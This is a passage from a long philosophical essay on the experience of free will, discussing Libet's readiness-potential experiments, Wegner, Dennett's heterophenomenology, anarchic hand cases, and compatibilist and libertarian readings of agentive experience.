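Dennett proposed treating reports like those of Campbell and Horgan with a method he called heterophenomenology, meaning the phenomenology of someone other than oneself. In *Who's On First?*, Dennett (2003) explains that a researcher records what people say about their experience, interprets it as an expression of what they believe, and takes no position on whether the beliefs are true. People have complete authority over how things seem to them, but not over what is happening inside them. He admitted that this neutrality can be creepy, since if someone ran into his laboratory shouting that the building was on fire, he would write down that they believed it.

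He thought good psychologists already worked like this. In the early 1970s, Roger Shepard showed people pairs of line drawings and asked whether they were views of the same object from different angles. Most people said they rotated one of the figures in their mind's eye. Shepard tested this by timing their answers. They took longer the further the figure had to turn, as if practised subjects were rotating an image at about 60 degrees a second. Even then, Zenon Pylyshyn and others proposed different explanations of the timings.

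By this standard, "I experience myself as the source of my actions" is good evidence that it seems so to the speaker. A theory has to explain why it seems so, but need not include a self that causes things. The rule also applies to Dennett's remark that we only witness a decision's arrival, which began as one researcher's introspection. Dennett himself wrote that such introspection isn't science until other people have taken part in proper experiments. The passive reports of Honoria Wells's subjects give his remark some support, but there were only six of them.

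### Libet's clock

Benjamin Libet, an American neurophysiologist, produced the most famous evidence that conscious decisions come after the brain has started preparing to act. In the early 1980s he asked people to watch a spot travel round a clock face once every 2.56 seconds and to flex a wrist whenever they felt like it. Afterwards they reported where the spot had been when they first felt the urge to move. During the task, electrodes on the scalp recorded the readiness potential, a slow change in voltage that comes before voluntary movements.

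When Libet's participants had not planned a movement in advance, the readiness potential began about 550 milliseconds before they moved. They reported feeling the urge to move about 200 milliseconds before the movement. Libet adjusted this to 150 milliseconds because the same people tended to date a touch on the skin about 50 milliseconds too early. Ota (2020) uses the adjusted figure in *Neuroscientific Threat to Free Will as Non-Veridicality of Agentive Experience*, so the brain is taken to have begun preparing the movement 400 milliseconds before the person was aware of wanting to make it.

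Later studies found longer gaps. In 2011 Itzhak Fried and colleagues recorded from electrodes inside the brain and found relevant activity about a second before the reported urge. In 2008 Chun Siong Soon and colleagues used brain scans to predict whether people would press a left or right button. Some predictive signals came seven seconds before people said they had chosen, but the predictions were only about 60% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing.

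Ota sets out the usual argument against free will in three steps:

1. Conscious will does not initiate the movements in these experiments.
2. If it doesn't, those movements are not free.
3. If those movements are not free, neither are everyday actions.

The first step depends on what the readiness potential measures, and in 2012 Aaron Schurger and colleagues proposed that much of it is noise. Brain activity rises and falls constantly, and someone with no reason to move at a particular moment may move when a random rise crosses a threshold. To find the readiness potential, researchers align many recordings at the moment of movement and average them. Since every recording then ends with a rise to the threshold, the average shows a gradual build-up, even if the brain had not committed to moving half a second earlier. If Schurger is right, the decision may have come much closer to the reported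 urge. The model is still disputed, and Ota cites a 2020 study by Eoin Travers and colleagues against it.

Dennett and Kinsbourne also doubt Libet's timing of the conscious urge. Libet's subjects had to judge where the spot was when they felt the urge. But the brain represents the spot's position, brightness and movement in different places and at different times, so there is no single moment when the spot "arrives" in consciousness. Libet had measured when the urge seemed to happen, not when the person became conscious of it. The two can differ, just as the sentence "Bill came to the party after Jane" mentions Bill first even though Jane arrived first.

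Libet thought that consciousness still had time to veto a movement. Dennett and Kinsbourne point out that a veto would be a conscious decision too, so by Libet's reasoning it should need a few hundred milliseconds of unconscious preparation.

### Wegner's case for an illusion

The psychologist Daniel Wegner argued in *The Illusion of Conscious Will* (2002) that the feeling of willing an action comes from inferring its cause, not perceiving it. In his account, unconscious processes produce the action, and other processes produce a thought about it. People then infer that the thought caused the action if the thought came just before the action, the two matched, and no other cause was obvious.

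In an experiment Wegner published with Thalia Wheatley in 1999, a participant and a secret accomplice moved a cursor together, with their fingers on the same board, over a screen of small pictures. Every so often they had to stop. On some rounds the accomplice forced the cursor to stop on a particular object, such as a swan, and the participant heard the word "swan" through headphones. Participants were more likely to say they had intended the stop if they heard the word one or five seconds before it than if they heard it thirty seconds before or just after.

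Wegner compared consciousness to the turn signals of a car, which accompany its turns without causing them. The Society of Catholic Scientists points out that Wegner cited Libet's work as consistent with this view but did not base his conclusions on it.

The cursor experiment shows that the feeling of having intended something can depend on inference, which can be wrong, but it doesn't show that intentions have no effect on what people do. Participants could make the mistake because two people were moving the cursor, whereas only the parent is using her phone. Wegner himself accepted that the feeling often matches a real connection between thought and action. Turn signals are also a poor comparison, since a driver usually signals left because of the same plan that makes her turn left.

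Wegner and Dennett agreed on much, including that people construct their sense of having decided. But Wegner wrote that we "inhabit an extraordinarily complicated machine", and Dennett questioned who this "we" was, apart from the machine. If no separate self inhabits the machine, there is no one to be deceived about who controls it.

### How small is the self?

Dennett's answer to Libet depends on how much the self includes. "If you make yourself really small, you can externalize virtually everything," he wrote in *Elbow Room*. *Response to De Caro, Lavazza, Lemos, and Pereboom* (Dennett, 2017) applies this point to Libet's experiments. They seem alarming if the self is a point in the brain that learns of each decision half a second late. But if the self includes the processes that prepare the movement, then the person started moving her wrist before she was aware of it. On Philosophy Talk's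 *Neuroscience and Free Will*, Dennett gave his reply to people who said "my brain made me do it", which was "Well, what would you want to make you do it?"

He also thought the important conscious choice had come earlier. He imagined a factory worker who handcuffs herself to levers that pull her hands clear each time the press comes down. She keeps her hands safe intentionally, though she may have made the decision weeks ago and never thinks about it now. Similarly, Libet's subjects consciously agreed to follow the instructions and then let some part of the brain determine the moment. The only lesson Dennett drew from Soon's scans was that someone lying in the scanner shouldn't play rock, paper, scissors against Soon for high stakes, since Soon might predict their moves.

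Morris, who wrote about philosophers' replies to Wegner, says Dennett's reply rests on the claim that Wegner and Libet had a mistaken notion of the self, and rejects that reply as a defence of free will. One difficulty is that a self that includes unconscious processes may include too many of them. The parent's brain also regulates her heartbeat, but she doesn't decide how fast her heart beats. Dennett needs a way to tell which unconscious processes count as her deciding. His account of control suggests one, since the process that moved her thumb would have worked differently if she had thought the meeting more urgent, whereas her heartbeat isn't regulated in response to such reasons. That seems a good answer, but it depends much more on his theory of control than on his theory of consciousness.

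Ota raises a different difficulty. Even if the wrist movements are free, people feel that they consciously start them at that moment, and Dennett defends their control by conceding that this part of their experience is wrong.

### Waiting for an urge

The third step of the argument, from wrist movements to everyday actions, is the weakest. Libet's subjects had no reason to move at one moment rather than another. Dennett and Kinsbourne compare the task to the motiveless acts in existentialist novels, and others have compared it to the dilemma of an ass standing between two equal piles of hay. Libet had also told his subjects to let the urge appear by itself, so it is not surprising that they felt it arrive.

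A parent choosing between a promise to her children and a meeting at work compares the two, and her decision depends on the comparison. Libet's data are not evidence either way about whether conscious thinking of this kind affects what people do. In 2019, Uri Maoz and colleagues directly compared arbitrary choices with ones that mattered. They had people choose between charities, sometimes with a large donation at stake and sometimes knowing that both charities would get the same amount. The usual readiness potential appeared before the arbitrary choices but was largely absent before the ones that mattered.

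Ordinary people may consider wrist movements better examples of free action than philosophers do. Ota cites experiments by Robert Deutschländer and colleagues in which participants attributed more freedom to immediate, conscious and undeliberated actions, like those in Libet's task. Libet's results may therefore still challenge what many people believe about free will, even if they have no bearing on decisions such as choosing a job.

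### The hand that picked up the tea

In Dennett's and Wegner's accounts, people credit themselves with actions largely by interpreting what they do. Tim Bayne and Elisabeth Pacherie argued in 2007 that this can't be the whole explanation. Some of the best evidence comes from patients with an anarchic hand. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the hand reaches for nearby objects, and the patient experiences its movements as involuntary. Ota quotes a report about a woman who had just said she would let her tea cool when her right hand lifted the steaming cup to her mouth. Her left hand had to put it back.

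Bayne (2008), in *The Phenomenology of Agency*, compares anarchic hand with utilisation behaviour, in which patients can't help using whatever is in front of them. They may put on a second pair of sunglasses over the first. In both disorders people do things that don't suit their goals. Patients with an anarchic hand say it has a will of its own, but patients with utilisation behaviour don't disown what they do. One man had an anarchic left hand and utilisation behaviour in his right, and only the left troubled him.

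If the sense of authorship came only from a story about what one would sensibly do, the patient should have disowned both hands. Bayne thinks the two disorders probably feel different, just as two lines in a visual illusion can still look unequal to someone who knows they are equal. He acknowledges that detailed descriptions of these patients' experiences are hard to find.

Bayne and Pacherie's alternative relies on a comparison within the motor system. When the brain sends a command to a muscle, it also predicts what the movement will feel like. If the resulting sensations match the prediction, the movement feels like one's own. Stories about oneself play a part later, when people judge what they were doing and why. Direct stimulation of the brain also suggests that the feeling can arise without much interpretation. When Michel Desmurget and colleagues applied a current to one region of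 the parietal cortex, a patient reported a desire to lick his lips. With a stronger current, patients thought they had moved. "I moved my mouth, I talked, what did I say?" one asked, though his mouth had stayed still.

Mylopoulos argues that awareness of acting can't be a sensory experience, because no sense, known or newly discovered, could provide it. In *A Cognitive Account of Agentive Awareness*, she proposes that it consists of thoughts people form based on their intentions. If she is right, Dennett is correct that people judge that they are the source of their actions, but wrong if he meant that they work this out afterwards from what they see themselves do.

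Bayne and Pacherie have good evidence about hand movements, but it doesn't settle Dennett's claim about decisions. The brain can compare the sensations it predicts from a movement with those that follow, which can explain why the movement feels like one's own. Deciding to stay at home produces no such sensations in the arm or the mouth, and nobody has shown that the brain predicts its own decisions and then checks the result. A parent's sense that she made up her mind to stay at home could still be largely a matter of interpretation.

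### Dancers, drivers and squirrels

Nida-Rümelin thinks the sense of being active is far more widespread than the sense of deciding. People have it when they move their legs absent-mindedly during a lecture, dance without planning their steps, or brake before they have had time to think. She also thinks we see others as active. When a squirrel runs up a tree, it seems to us to be doing something, rather than having something happen to its legs.

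If she is right, a theory of decision can't produce the feeling. People don't assume a decision behind every tap of the foot, and nobody watching a squirrel needs an elaborate story about its motives. She suggests that active behaviour may have begun with the first simple forms of consciousness, long before such stories existed.

More controversially, Nida-Rümelin holds that when people experience themselves as active, they experience their behaviour as coming from them in a way that rules out its being causally determined by earlier events, including their own desires and the underlying brain processes. Reasons can still motivate the behaviour. The squirrel runs because it is frightened, and the parent presses red in the light of her promise. But Nida-Rümelin distinguishes acting in the light of a reason from having brain events cause the action.

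She therefore agrees with compatibilists that Luther could have spoken out freely even if his convictions left him no alternative, because he would still have been active in speaking. But she thinks that if earlier physical events had determined his speech, he would not have been doing anything at all. In her view, physical determinism conflicts with every action, free or unfree, so philosophers who describe it as a special problem for free will are mistaken.

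The argument depends on the step from "the squirrel is doing it" to "nothing earlier determines it", which Nida-Rümelin adopts here as a working assumption and plans to defend elsewhere. A toy squirrel stops looking active once we learn that it runs on clockwork, but we also learn then that it can't see the tree and isn't afraid of us, which may be enough to explain the change. Nida-Rümelin's argument also requires experience to present an action as undetermined by anything physical. Bayne doubts that it could, since it isn't obvious that any perceptual system can do that.

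### What people say and what they feel

Some critics think that Dennett's method, heterophenomenology, prevents him from explaining the sense of being the source of a decision. Zahavi objects in *Killing The Straw Man* that it studies what people say about their conscious experiences rather than the experiences themselves, because it is neutral about whether those experiences exist. If a parent says "it was my decision," Dennett could, on this view, explain why she says so without explaining what making the decision was like.

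Joseph Levine had made a similar complaint in 1994, arguing that a theory must explain conscious experiences themselves and not only judgements about them. Dennett replied that if people have experiences they don't believe they have, those experiences are as inaccessible to them as to anyone else, so they add no usable data. He added that if people believe they have experiences they don't have, a theory needs to explain the beliefs rather than the experiences. If someone says that part of her experience is impossible to describe, the researcher records that too.

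The first half of this reply is too quick. Someone may notice the hum of a refrigerator only when it stops, and realise that she had been hearing it for an hour. She had no belief about the hum during that hour, but it wasn't wholly inaccessible to her. The sense of being the source of one's actions could be similar, since many philosophers describe it as faint and at the edge of awareness. Dennett could add her later belief to his data, but he would then have to decide whether to trust it as evidence of what she had experienced earlier, and neutrality doesn't help him decide.

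Max Velmans recommends trusting subjects' reports of their experience more than Dennett does. In *Heterophenomenology versus Critical Phenomenology*, he defends "critical phenomenology", an approach based on the assumption that researchers also have experiences and can describe them much as their subjects do. David Chalmers, who likes this approach, says that scientists should accept reports as a guide to experience unless they have specific reasons for doubt. Dennett challenged both of them to name an experiment that their approach would allow and his would forbid. Chalmers conceded that there was none and said that the approaches differed in how to interpret the results.

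A doctor might convince the woman with the anarchic hand that lifting the cup of tea was her action, since her own brain moved the hand. Presumably it still wouldn't feel like her action. Dennett's method, heterophenomenology, can accommodate this by recording a further belief, that the movement doesn't feel like hers. But his explanation in *Elbow Room*, that people insert themselves into their actions wherever theory demands, doesn't cover the case, because she now believes that she lifted the cup and the feeling has not followed. So the critics have a stronger case against that explanation than against heterophenomenology.

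### Agent causation without indeterminism

Philosophers on both sides have tended to assume that if people experience themselves, and not their mental states, as causing their actions, then their experience favours libertarianism. In *The phenomenology of agency and deterministic agent causation*, Pereboom (2015) thinks that the experience, together with further theoretical considerations, supports the view that agents cause their actions, but that the experience doesn't strongly support the view that nothing determines them to do so.

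Ned Markosian and Dana Nelkin have defended theories of this kind. On such a theory, the parent herself causes the decision to press red, and this is not just another way of saying that her memory of the promise causes it. But the past and the laws of nature may determine that she will cause it. She can therefore be the source of the decision, and Horgan's description of acting can be exactly right, even in a deterministic world.

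Libertarians will object that this theory calls the agent a cause but gives her none of the independence that made agent causation attractive. Dennett would object to agent causation itself, which he called a fantasy that responsible people don't need. Once earlier events determine what the agent will cause, it is hard to say what she contributes beyond her beliefs and desires. The best answer is probably that the theory was meant to fit the experience of choosing, but that helps only if people experience the self as a cause separate from its mental states.

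Experiencing oneself as the source of a decision may not involve experiencing oneself as a cause over and above one's mental states. Bayne gives the example of a dog that frightens a child by barking. We see the dog make the child run away by seeing it bark, and nobody thinks the dog must be a cause over and above its barking. In the same way, the parent may experience herself as causing the decision because she experiences herself as someone who wants to keep her promise. Horgan and his co-authors are right that she doesn't experience her wish moving her thumb, but it doesn't follow that she experiences the movement as having no mental cause.

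### A self with nothing filled in

Bayne also describes a view on which the self is only a placeholder in the experience of acting. On this view, the experience distinguishes what the parent does, such as pressing red, from what happens to her, such as her thumb landing on green when her son bumps her elbow. It contains nothing more about what she is, so it could be accurate whether the self is a soul, a living body, a collection of mental states, or the main character of a story.

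This would suit Dennett well. It also resembles Steven Byrnes's account in *Intuitive self-models 3. The Homunculus*, where most people's intuitive picture of their own minds includes an "Active Self" that makes decisions and that they treat as the root cause of whatever they do freely. The picture requires such a cause even if nothing in the brain corresponds to it.

Bayne is inclined to go further. He thinks that when people struggle to stay awake at the wheel or turn down a second helping of dessert, they seem to be things that strive against some of their own mental states, and that a mere collection of mental states couldn't do that. Harry Frankfurt's followers might say that the self in such a struggle consists of the desires a person endorses. Bayne considers this kind of answer but thinks it doesn't fit the experience.

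A placeholder for the self may be enough even here. When the parent's thumb drifts towards the green button and she pulls it back, it seems to her that she is resisting the urge to answer, not that one desire has outweighed another. But it could seem that way simply because the experience leaves out what she consists of. Similarly, when she watches her son push a door open, she sees him do it without seeing the muscles and nerves involved.

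## Whether the experience is accurate if determinism is true

When a parent feels that she could press either of two buttons, her experience may leave out the causes of her choice, just as her view of her son at the door leaves out his muscles. If so, the experience can be accurate whether or not determinism is true. But if she experiences the choice as one that nothing settles in advance, determinism would make the experience inaccurate.

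Asking whether the experience is accurate assumes that a feeling can be accurate or inaccurate. An experience has accuracy conditions if it presents the world as being a certain way. Seeing a table as square is accurate only if the table is square. Some philosophers think that an itch presents nothing, and Deery and Nahmias mention that experiences of agency might be like itches. An example in Deery's *Is agentive experience compatible with determinism?* (2014) makes this likeness hard to believe. You wake at night and consider switching on the light, and you feel free to do it or to lie still. On another night a drug has paralysed you without your knowledge, and you feel the same. It is natural to say that the feeling was accurate on the first night and inaccurate on the second.

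The experience of choosing may have no bearing on whether determinism is true. Philosophers of perception disagree about whether people see only simple properties, such as redness and squareness, or also see something as an apple. Tim Bayne draws the same contrast for agency. On a sparse view, people experience themselves only as acting, with some control and effort. On a richer view, they also experience themselves as acting freely. Shaun Nichols has called the experience too "anemic" for its accuracy to depend on whether determinism is false.

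If the sparse view is right, Campbell and Searle reported what they believed about choosing, not how it felt. The case of the woman whose anarchic hand lifted her tea is evidence that the sense of acting is more than a belief, but it doesn't show that the sense of being able to do something else is too. So the sparse view may well be true. Its defenders still have to explain why so many people take their choices to feel undetermined. Deery and Nahmias warn that compatibilists who deny that choices even seem undetermined risk ignoring one of the main motivations for incompatibilism.

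### Reading too much into the feeling

Terry Horgan thinks that the experience of choosing is rich and that determinism would not make it false. *Causal Compatibilism about Agentive Phenomenology* starts from a fact that seems to favour his opponents. People sometimes experience their own movements as caused, as when a swinging door knocks someone's arm forward or a sudden pain makes her wince. Such a movement feels bound to happen and doesn't feel like an action, even when its cause is one of her own mental states. But someone who hands her wallet to a gunman still feels that she could refuse, though refusing would be crazy. Nobody seems able to experience a single movement in both ways at once, and the obvious explanation is that feeling free includes feeling uncaused.

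Horgan's alternative depends on a distinction between attending to an experience and judging it. Someone attends to an experience of red by noticing what it is like, and judges it by classifying it, perhaps as red, or by mistake as green. Dogs presumably feel themselves acting, but they lack the concepts to judge what that feeling implies. As Deery describes the view, attending can't go wrong, and judging rarely does when the experience is simple.

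People judge their experience much less reliably when the feature in question is hard to notice. Most of the visual field is blurred, but few people realise it, because whatever they look at to check comes into focus. Horgan thinks people also can't simply notice whether their experience is compatible with determinism. When he attends to his own experience of acting and asks whether determinism would make it false, he finds no answer either way. People who think they find one have made a judgement, and he suggests two reasons why that judgement tends to be incompatibilist.

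One is a slip between two claims about the parent's experience:

- It does not present her choice as determined.
- It presents her choice as not determined.

A person making a choice can confirm, by attending to her experience, that it doesn't represent her choice as determined. It doesn't follow that the experience represents her choice as undetermined, just as a photograph of a house can leave out the plumbing without showing that the house has none.

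The other reason is that the standard for calling something free changes with the conversation. Deery illustrates this kind of change with an example from David Lewis. Compared with an ape, Lewis could speak Finnish, because he had a suitable larynx and nervous system. But he couldn't speak it by the standard for hiring an interpreter, because he had never learned the language. In most conversations about freedom, people want to know about threats, addictions and the like. Horgan thinks that asking about determinism raises the standard until no determined action counts as free. The incompatibilist answer is then correct by the new standard, but people don't notice the change and conclude that their experience had met that standard all along. The participants in Deery and colleagues' experiments may have done this, since they answered the crucial question just after a lesson on determinism.

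Put briefly, the argument is:

1. The feeling of freedom doesn't present a choice as determined.
2. It doesn't present a choice in any way that requires the choice to be undetermined.
3. If both are true, the feeling can be accurate in a deterministic world.
4. So determinism alone would not make the feeling false.

The second premise is the weakest, since on Horgan's own account nobody can confirm it by attending to the experience. He supports it by asking what the feeling is for. A bear needs to distinguish berries it can reach from a boulder that will roll down the mountain whatever the bear does, so a vivid difference between "I can" and "this is going to happen" helps it survive. The bear would gain nothing more if the feeling of "I can" also required its movements to have no determining causes.

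Nichols has raised a good objection to the idea that people mistakenly conclude their choices are undetermined because they don't experience them as determined. People don't experience their headaches as determined either, yet they don't conclude that their headaches are undetermined. The absence of an experience of being determined is therefore not enough to explain the mistake.

Horgan and Timmons (2022), in *Is Agentive Freedom a Secondary Quality?*, offer a refinement that might answer Nichols. When people perceive one thing causing another, they typically see something like one billiard ball striking another, a process that unfolds without anyone's intervention. People do experience their actions as not being processes of that kind. But many causal processes can't be experienced like the billiard balls, including those that control digestion and those by which the brain moves a muscle.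 People may notice that pressing a button doesn't feel like one ball hitting another, and wrongly conclude that it feels like something with no determining cause. They aren't tempted to conclude this about a headache, because nobody experiences a headache as something she is doing.

One of Deery's two further objections is that worries about freedom can arise without any talk of determinism. When people hear that Black would have stopped Jones from deciding against the killing, they may doubt that Jones was free to decide against it, though no one has raised the standard. Determinism then seems to threaten everyone's freedom as Black threatens Jones's. Horgan could answer that Black is an unusual obstacle, and that imagining one behind every decision raises the standard.

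Deery's other objection is harder to answer. Horgan's slip concerns the causes that led up to a choice, but people who are deliberating look ahead to several futures that all seem open to them. Some philosophers with no libertarian theory to defend describe this as an experience of real openness. Hume, a compatibilist, called the experience of the "liberty of indifference" false, so he evidently thought it presented something incompatible with determinism.

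In Richard Holton's 2009 account, the feeling has more content. It correctly presents the choice as unsettled by people's beliefs, desires and intentions, and their only mistake is to overlook other processes that may settle it. This fits Campbell's report better than the view that the feeling has no content about determinism, because Campbell described something positive. Holton's account is also riskier, because the feeling he describes would be false if the parent's beliefs, desires and intentions did settle her choice.

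Holton also thought that the experience of freedom includes the sense that keeping a resolution takes effort. People who hear that everything is determined may conclude, as a fatalist would, that effort is pointless. He used this to explain a 2008 experiment in which Kathleen Vohs and Jonathan Schooler found that people cheated more after reading a text arguing for determinism. If he was right, the readers may have stopped trying without thinking that freedom requires indeterminism. But most later attempts to repeat the result have failed, so it is weak evidence about how people experience freedom.

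### A second standard of accuracy

Deery's other approach is to grant that choosing feels undetermined and ask whether the feeling could be accurate even if determinism is true. He takes the idea from David Chalmers's work on colour.

A ripe apple looks red, as if redness were spread over its surface. Its redness doesn't seem to be a mere tendency to affect people's eyes, or a microscopic structure that reflects certain wavelengths. But physicists have found no such simple redness in apples. Galileo and Newton concluded that nothing is coloured in the way it looks, which seems to make every experience of colour an illusion.

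In 2006 Chalmers proposed that an experience of colour has two kinds of content, and so two standards of accuracy. By the perfect standard, seeing an apple as red is accurate only if the apple has simple redness, which would happen only in an imaginary world he calls Eden. By the imperfect standard, it is accurate if the apple has whatever property normally causes people to experience red. This property is the one that comes closest, in our world, to doing what simple redness would do in Eden. Seeing an ordinary red apple as red is accurate by the imperfect standard, unlike hallucinating one.

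Deery applies the same reasoning to the experience of being able to do otherwise:

1. Suppose that the experience presents a choice as undetermined, so that it is perfectly accurate only in a libertarian world.
2. Like an experience of colour, it also has a second content, which is accurate if the properties that normally underlie such experiences are present.
3. In a deterministic world, those properties play the role of libertarian freedom well enough.
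4. So most experiences of freedom are accurate by the second standard, even if determinism is true.

This explains the difference between the two nights. Whatever normally underlies the feeling that you can switch on the light is present on the first night, but part of it is missing on the second, when the drug has paralysed you.

An obvious objection is that this makes it too easy for an experience to be accurate, since almost any illusion has a normal cause. Many widows and widowers sometimes feel that their dead spouse is in the room. Suppose grief normally causes this feeling. If an experience needed only its normal cause to be accurate, the feeling would be accurate whenever grief caused it, which is absurd.

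Deery can answer that an experience is accurate only if its normal cause also does roughly what the thing presented would do. Grief can't answer a question or open a window, as a husband in the room could. But the surface of an apple does much of what simple redness would do. It belongs to the apple, stays there when nobody is looking, and makes the apple look different from a green one.

So the argument depends mostly on the third premise, which is also the weakest. The abilities that people have in a deterministic world do some of what libertarian freedom would do. The parent responds to reasons, her choice depends on her deliberation, and if she chooses green, the phone will answer the call. But libertarian freedom would also make both buttons available to her with everything up to that moment the same, which her abilities don't do if determinism is true. Deery sets responsibility aside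 and discusses only the freedom to do otherwise, so he can't treat making both buttons available as a minor part of the role. He acknowledges that he has more to say about how compatibilist properties could play that role.

In the example of the light, the feeling is the same on both nights, and its immediate causes in the brain could be the same too. Deery therefore can't count the feeling as wrong on the second night by looking only at its causes. He appeals instead to whatever "relevant" properties are ordinarily present when people feel free. A working arm is relevant and a heartbeat presumably isn't, though both are ordinarily present, and it is hard to explain the difference without already having an account of freedom. The two-content view may be better for showing that a compatibilist account of freedom could fit the experience than for showing which account is right.

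Deery offers the second standard only as the best fallback for compatibilists if the feeling turns out not to be compatibilist. He admits that Horgan's view is simpler if the feeling is compatibilist, and he has also defended the account based on mental simulation, on which the feeling only seems libertarian.

### False experiences and true judgements

A compatibilist could also accept that the feeling is false and deny that this matters to free will. Horgan and Timmons call this position illusionist compatibilism and compare it with Horgan's own, which they call uniform compatibilism. Guillon (2021), in *Free Will and Determinism in the Debates Between Analytic Philosophy and Neuroscience*, traces back to Spinoza the view that our experience of freedom is illusory but we have a real freedom that is compatible with necessity.

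The illusionist view of freedom is again modelled on colour, this time on the account of colour that Horgan himself accepts. On that account, nothing in the world has the simple redness that people experience, so the experience is always false. But when someone judges that an apple is red, she attributes something else to it, such as a disposition to look red in good light, and her judgement is often true. On the illusionist view, the parent's feeling that nothing settles her choice is likewise false, but her judgement that she chose freely is true, because it requires only compatibilist freedom.

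| View | Does the feeling present the choice as undetermined? | Would the feeling be accurate under determinism? | Could the parent's judgement that she chose freely be true under determinism? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform compatibilism | No | Yes | Yes |
| Two contents | Yes, for the sake of argument | Yes, but only by the second standard | Yes |
| Illusionist compatibilism | Yes | No | Yes |

The illusionist can also explain the difference between the two nights. If determinism is true, your feeling that you can switch on the light is false on both nights. But your judgement that you can switch it on is true on the first night, when your arm works, and false on the second, when it is paralysed. So compatibilists don't need Deery's second standard just to distinguish the two cases.

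This view is weakest where it separates the judgement from the feeling. The parent presumably judges that she could have pressed green partly because it felt that way, and it would be odd if she meant something quite different from what she had felt. There is some evidence that ordinary judgements are compatibilist, as Horgan argues. People tell free actions from unfree ones by asking about threats and drugs, and they are confident in their answers without holding any view about determinism. But this evidence equally supports Horgan's own position that the feeling and the judgement agree.

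Horgan and Timmons think the comparison with colour fails in any case. Anyone who looks at an apple can tell that the redness seems to be on its surface, but nobody can tell so easily that a choice seems undetermined. They ask readers to imagine two experiences of acting freely, one that leaves open whether the action has causes and one that presents it as having none. They don't think anyone can imagine a difference in how the two would feel. They conclude that people can have only one of these experiences, and they argue that it is the first. In their view, people can experience something as lacking a feature only if they can also experience things as having it. People seem to experience only processes like the collision of billiard balls as caused, so they can experience an action as unlike a collision but not as wholly uncaused.

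If nobody can imagine a difference between a silent experience and a libertarian one, the test can also support the conclusion that there is no fact about which one people have. Horgan's earlier paper allows for this, suggesting that the content of the experience might be indeterminate on the matter. That would explain why introspective philosophers have disagreed for so long, and it is close to what Nichols meant by calling the experience anemic.

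Horgan and Timmons's appeal to evolution is weaker still. They argue that there is no obvious reason why people would have evolved a libertarian experience, especially a false one, whereas colour vision helps people tell things apart. But colour vision is useful because it lets people distinguish ripe fruit from unripe. An experience that presented colours as they really are would presumably work just as well, yet on their own view people have a false one. An equally misleading experience could have evolved to mark the difference between acting and being pushed.

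Horgan and Timmons also point out that it is notoriously hard to form a clear idea of a choice that is neither determined nor a matter of chance. If people can't conceive of libertarian freedom, it seems doubtful that they experience it. Horgan and Timmons also mention a free will sceptic's reply to this. An experience of freedom might present something that can't exist, as drawings of the Penrose triangle do by showing corners that couldn't join up in a real object.

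Horgan and Timmons concede that their case is much weaker against libertarians and sceptics than against illusionists. Someone who thinks all freedom is libertarian can say that the experience correctly reflects what freedom would be, which would explain why nobody can imagine a silent version. Illusionists can't say this, because they think real freedom is compatibilist. Horgan and Timmons therefore rely on other evidence for compatibilism, about the concept of freedom and about how people and the world work. If compatibilism is assumed, they have good reasons to prefer the uniform view, but the experience alone doesn't show that they are right.

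### Trusting the feeling until something defeats it

Libertarians can ask why anyone should correct or reinterpret the experience. *Libertarianism as Explanatory Hypothesis* quotes Samuel Johnson: "All theory is against the freedom of will; all experience for it." People believe they are sitting on a chair because they can see and feel it, without first proving that they aren't dreaming. If the experience of choosing deserves the same trust, it gives people a reason to believe their choices are undetermined, unless they find evidence to the contrary.

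Timothy O'Connor's description of deciding whether to take an autumn walk might seem to make him a natural defender of this argument. But O'Connor (2019), in *How Do We Know That We Are Free?*, points out how much it takes for granted about human psychology:

- People in every culture have the experience.
- It produces the belief in freedom, and not the other way round.
- Making a deliberate choice reliably causes the experience or includes it.
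- People infer that others are free from the assumption that others are like themselves, since they experience only their own choices.

O'Connor doesn't think anyone has disproved these assumptions, but he finds them much less evident than the corresponding assumptions about the senses. He now prefers to treat belief in freedom as a starting point for understanding other people, just as belief in a regular causal order is a starting point for science. Such a belief would not need support from experience. He still finds it plausible that we experience ourselves as having a power to settle what our motives leave unsettled, and that this power requires indeterminism, but he calls the claim "controversial and difficult to adjudicate".

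Peter van Inwagen, another libertarian, rejected the appeal to introspection altogether. He objected that if introspection could show the parent that she is free, and freedom requires indeterminism, then she could apparently learn by looking inward that her brain is not a deterministic system. Guillon (2013), in *Van Inwagen on introspected freedom*, argues that this objection is inconclusive unless one accepts general scepticism about perception. If the parent sees her hand, it follows that she isn't a brain in a vat that only seems to have hands. Looking at her hand can't rule that possibility out, yet most people think she knows she has a hand. Guillon adds that the objection conflicts with van Inwagen's own case for free will, which starts from moral responsibility. If introspection can't reveal that determinism is false, it is unclear how reflection on morality could.

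Guillon's reply removes one objection, but the comparison with sight remains imperfect. People can check what they see by touching it or asking somebody else to look. As Dennett pointed out, nobody can return to exactly the same state and choose again. The experience of undetermined choice therefore has no record of success like sight's. It may still deserve some trust, but less than sight does.

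Another reason for caution is that people's beliefs about free will may influence how choosing feels to them. Deery suggests this could happen without their realising it. Some evidence suggests that the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal, is stronger in people who grew up among buildings with many right angles, perhaps because they learned to read such angles as signs of distance. If an unspoken belief in libertarian freedom similarly makes choices feel undetermined, the feeling is no evidence for the belief. Nobody has shown that this happens, but O'Connor's second assumption can be true only if it doesn't.

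Another attempt to discredit the experience is less successful. Horgan and Bayne have both argued that psychologists' discovery of many unconscious influences on choice is already evidence against libertarianism. O'Connor replies that libertarians accept such influences and deny only that together they determine every choice. He allows that neuroscientists might one day find good evidence that they do. He would then expect people to adopt a more modest idea of freedom, because he thinks they couldn't stop holding one another responsible. Van Inwagen has said that he would give up incompatibilism instead.

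Even if people should trust the experience, it may not support libertarianism in particular. *Libertarianism and agentive experience* (2023) argues that people's experience gives them some reason to think they are free but doesn't support the claim that freedom requires indeterminism. A libertarian would need another argument for that claim, such as the consequence argument. This seems right if the experience doesn't represent earlier causes or is indeterminate about them. A compatibilist could then cite the same experience as evidence that people have the freedom she describes.

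### A name for something that doesn't exist

Gregg Caruso agrees with libertarians about what the experience presents, but he thinks it is false and that free will therefore doesn't exist. In *Consciousness and Free Will*, he criticises the libertarian argument from introspection, which he introduces with Ledger Wood's description of a mind "directly aware of its freedom" as it decides. In 2015 he argued that the same experience is also a problem for compatibilists, because it helps fix what "free will" refers to.

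When people discover that they were badly wrong about something, they may conclude that it doesn't exist, as they did with witches, or that it is different from what they had thought, as they did when they learned that whales aren't fish. Nichols argued that both responses can be legitimate for free will, because the standards for whether a word refers to anything vary with the context. The sentence "free will exists" would therefore be true in some contexts and false in others.

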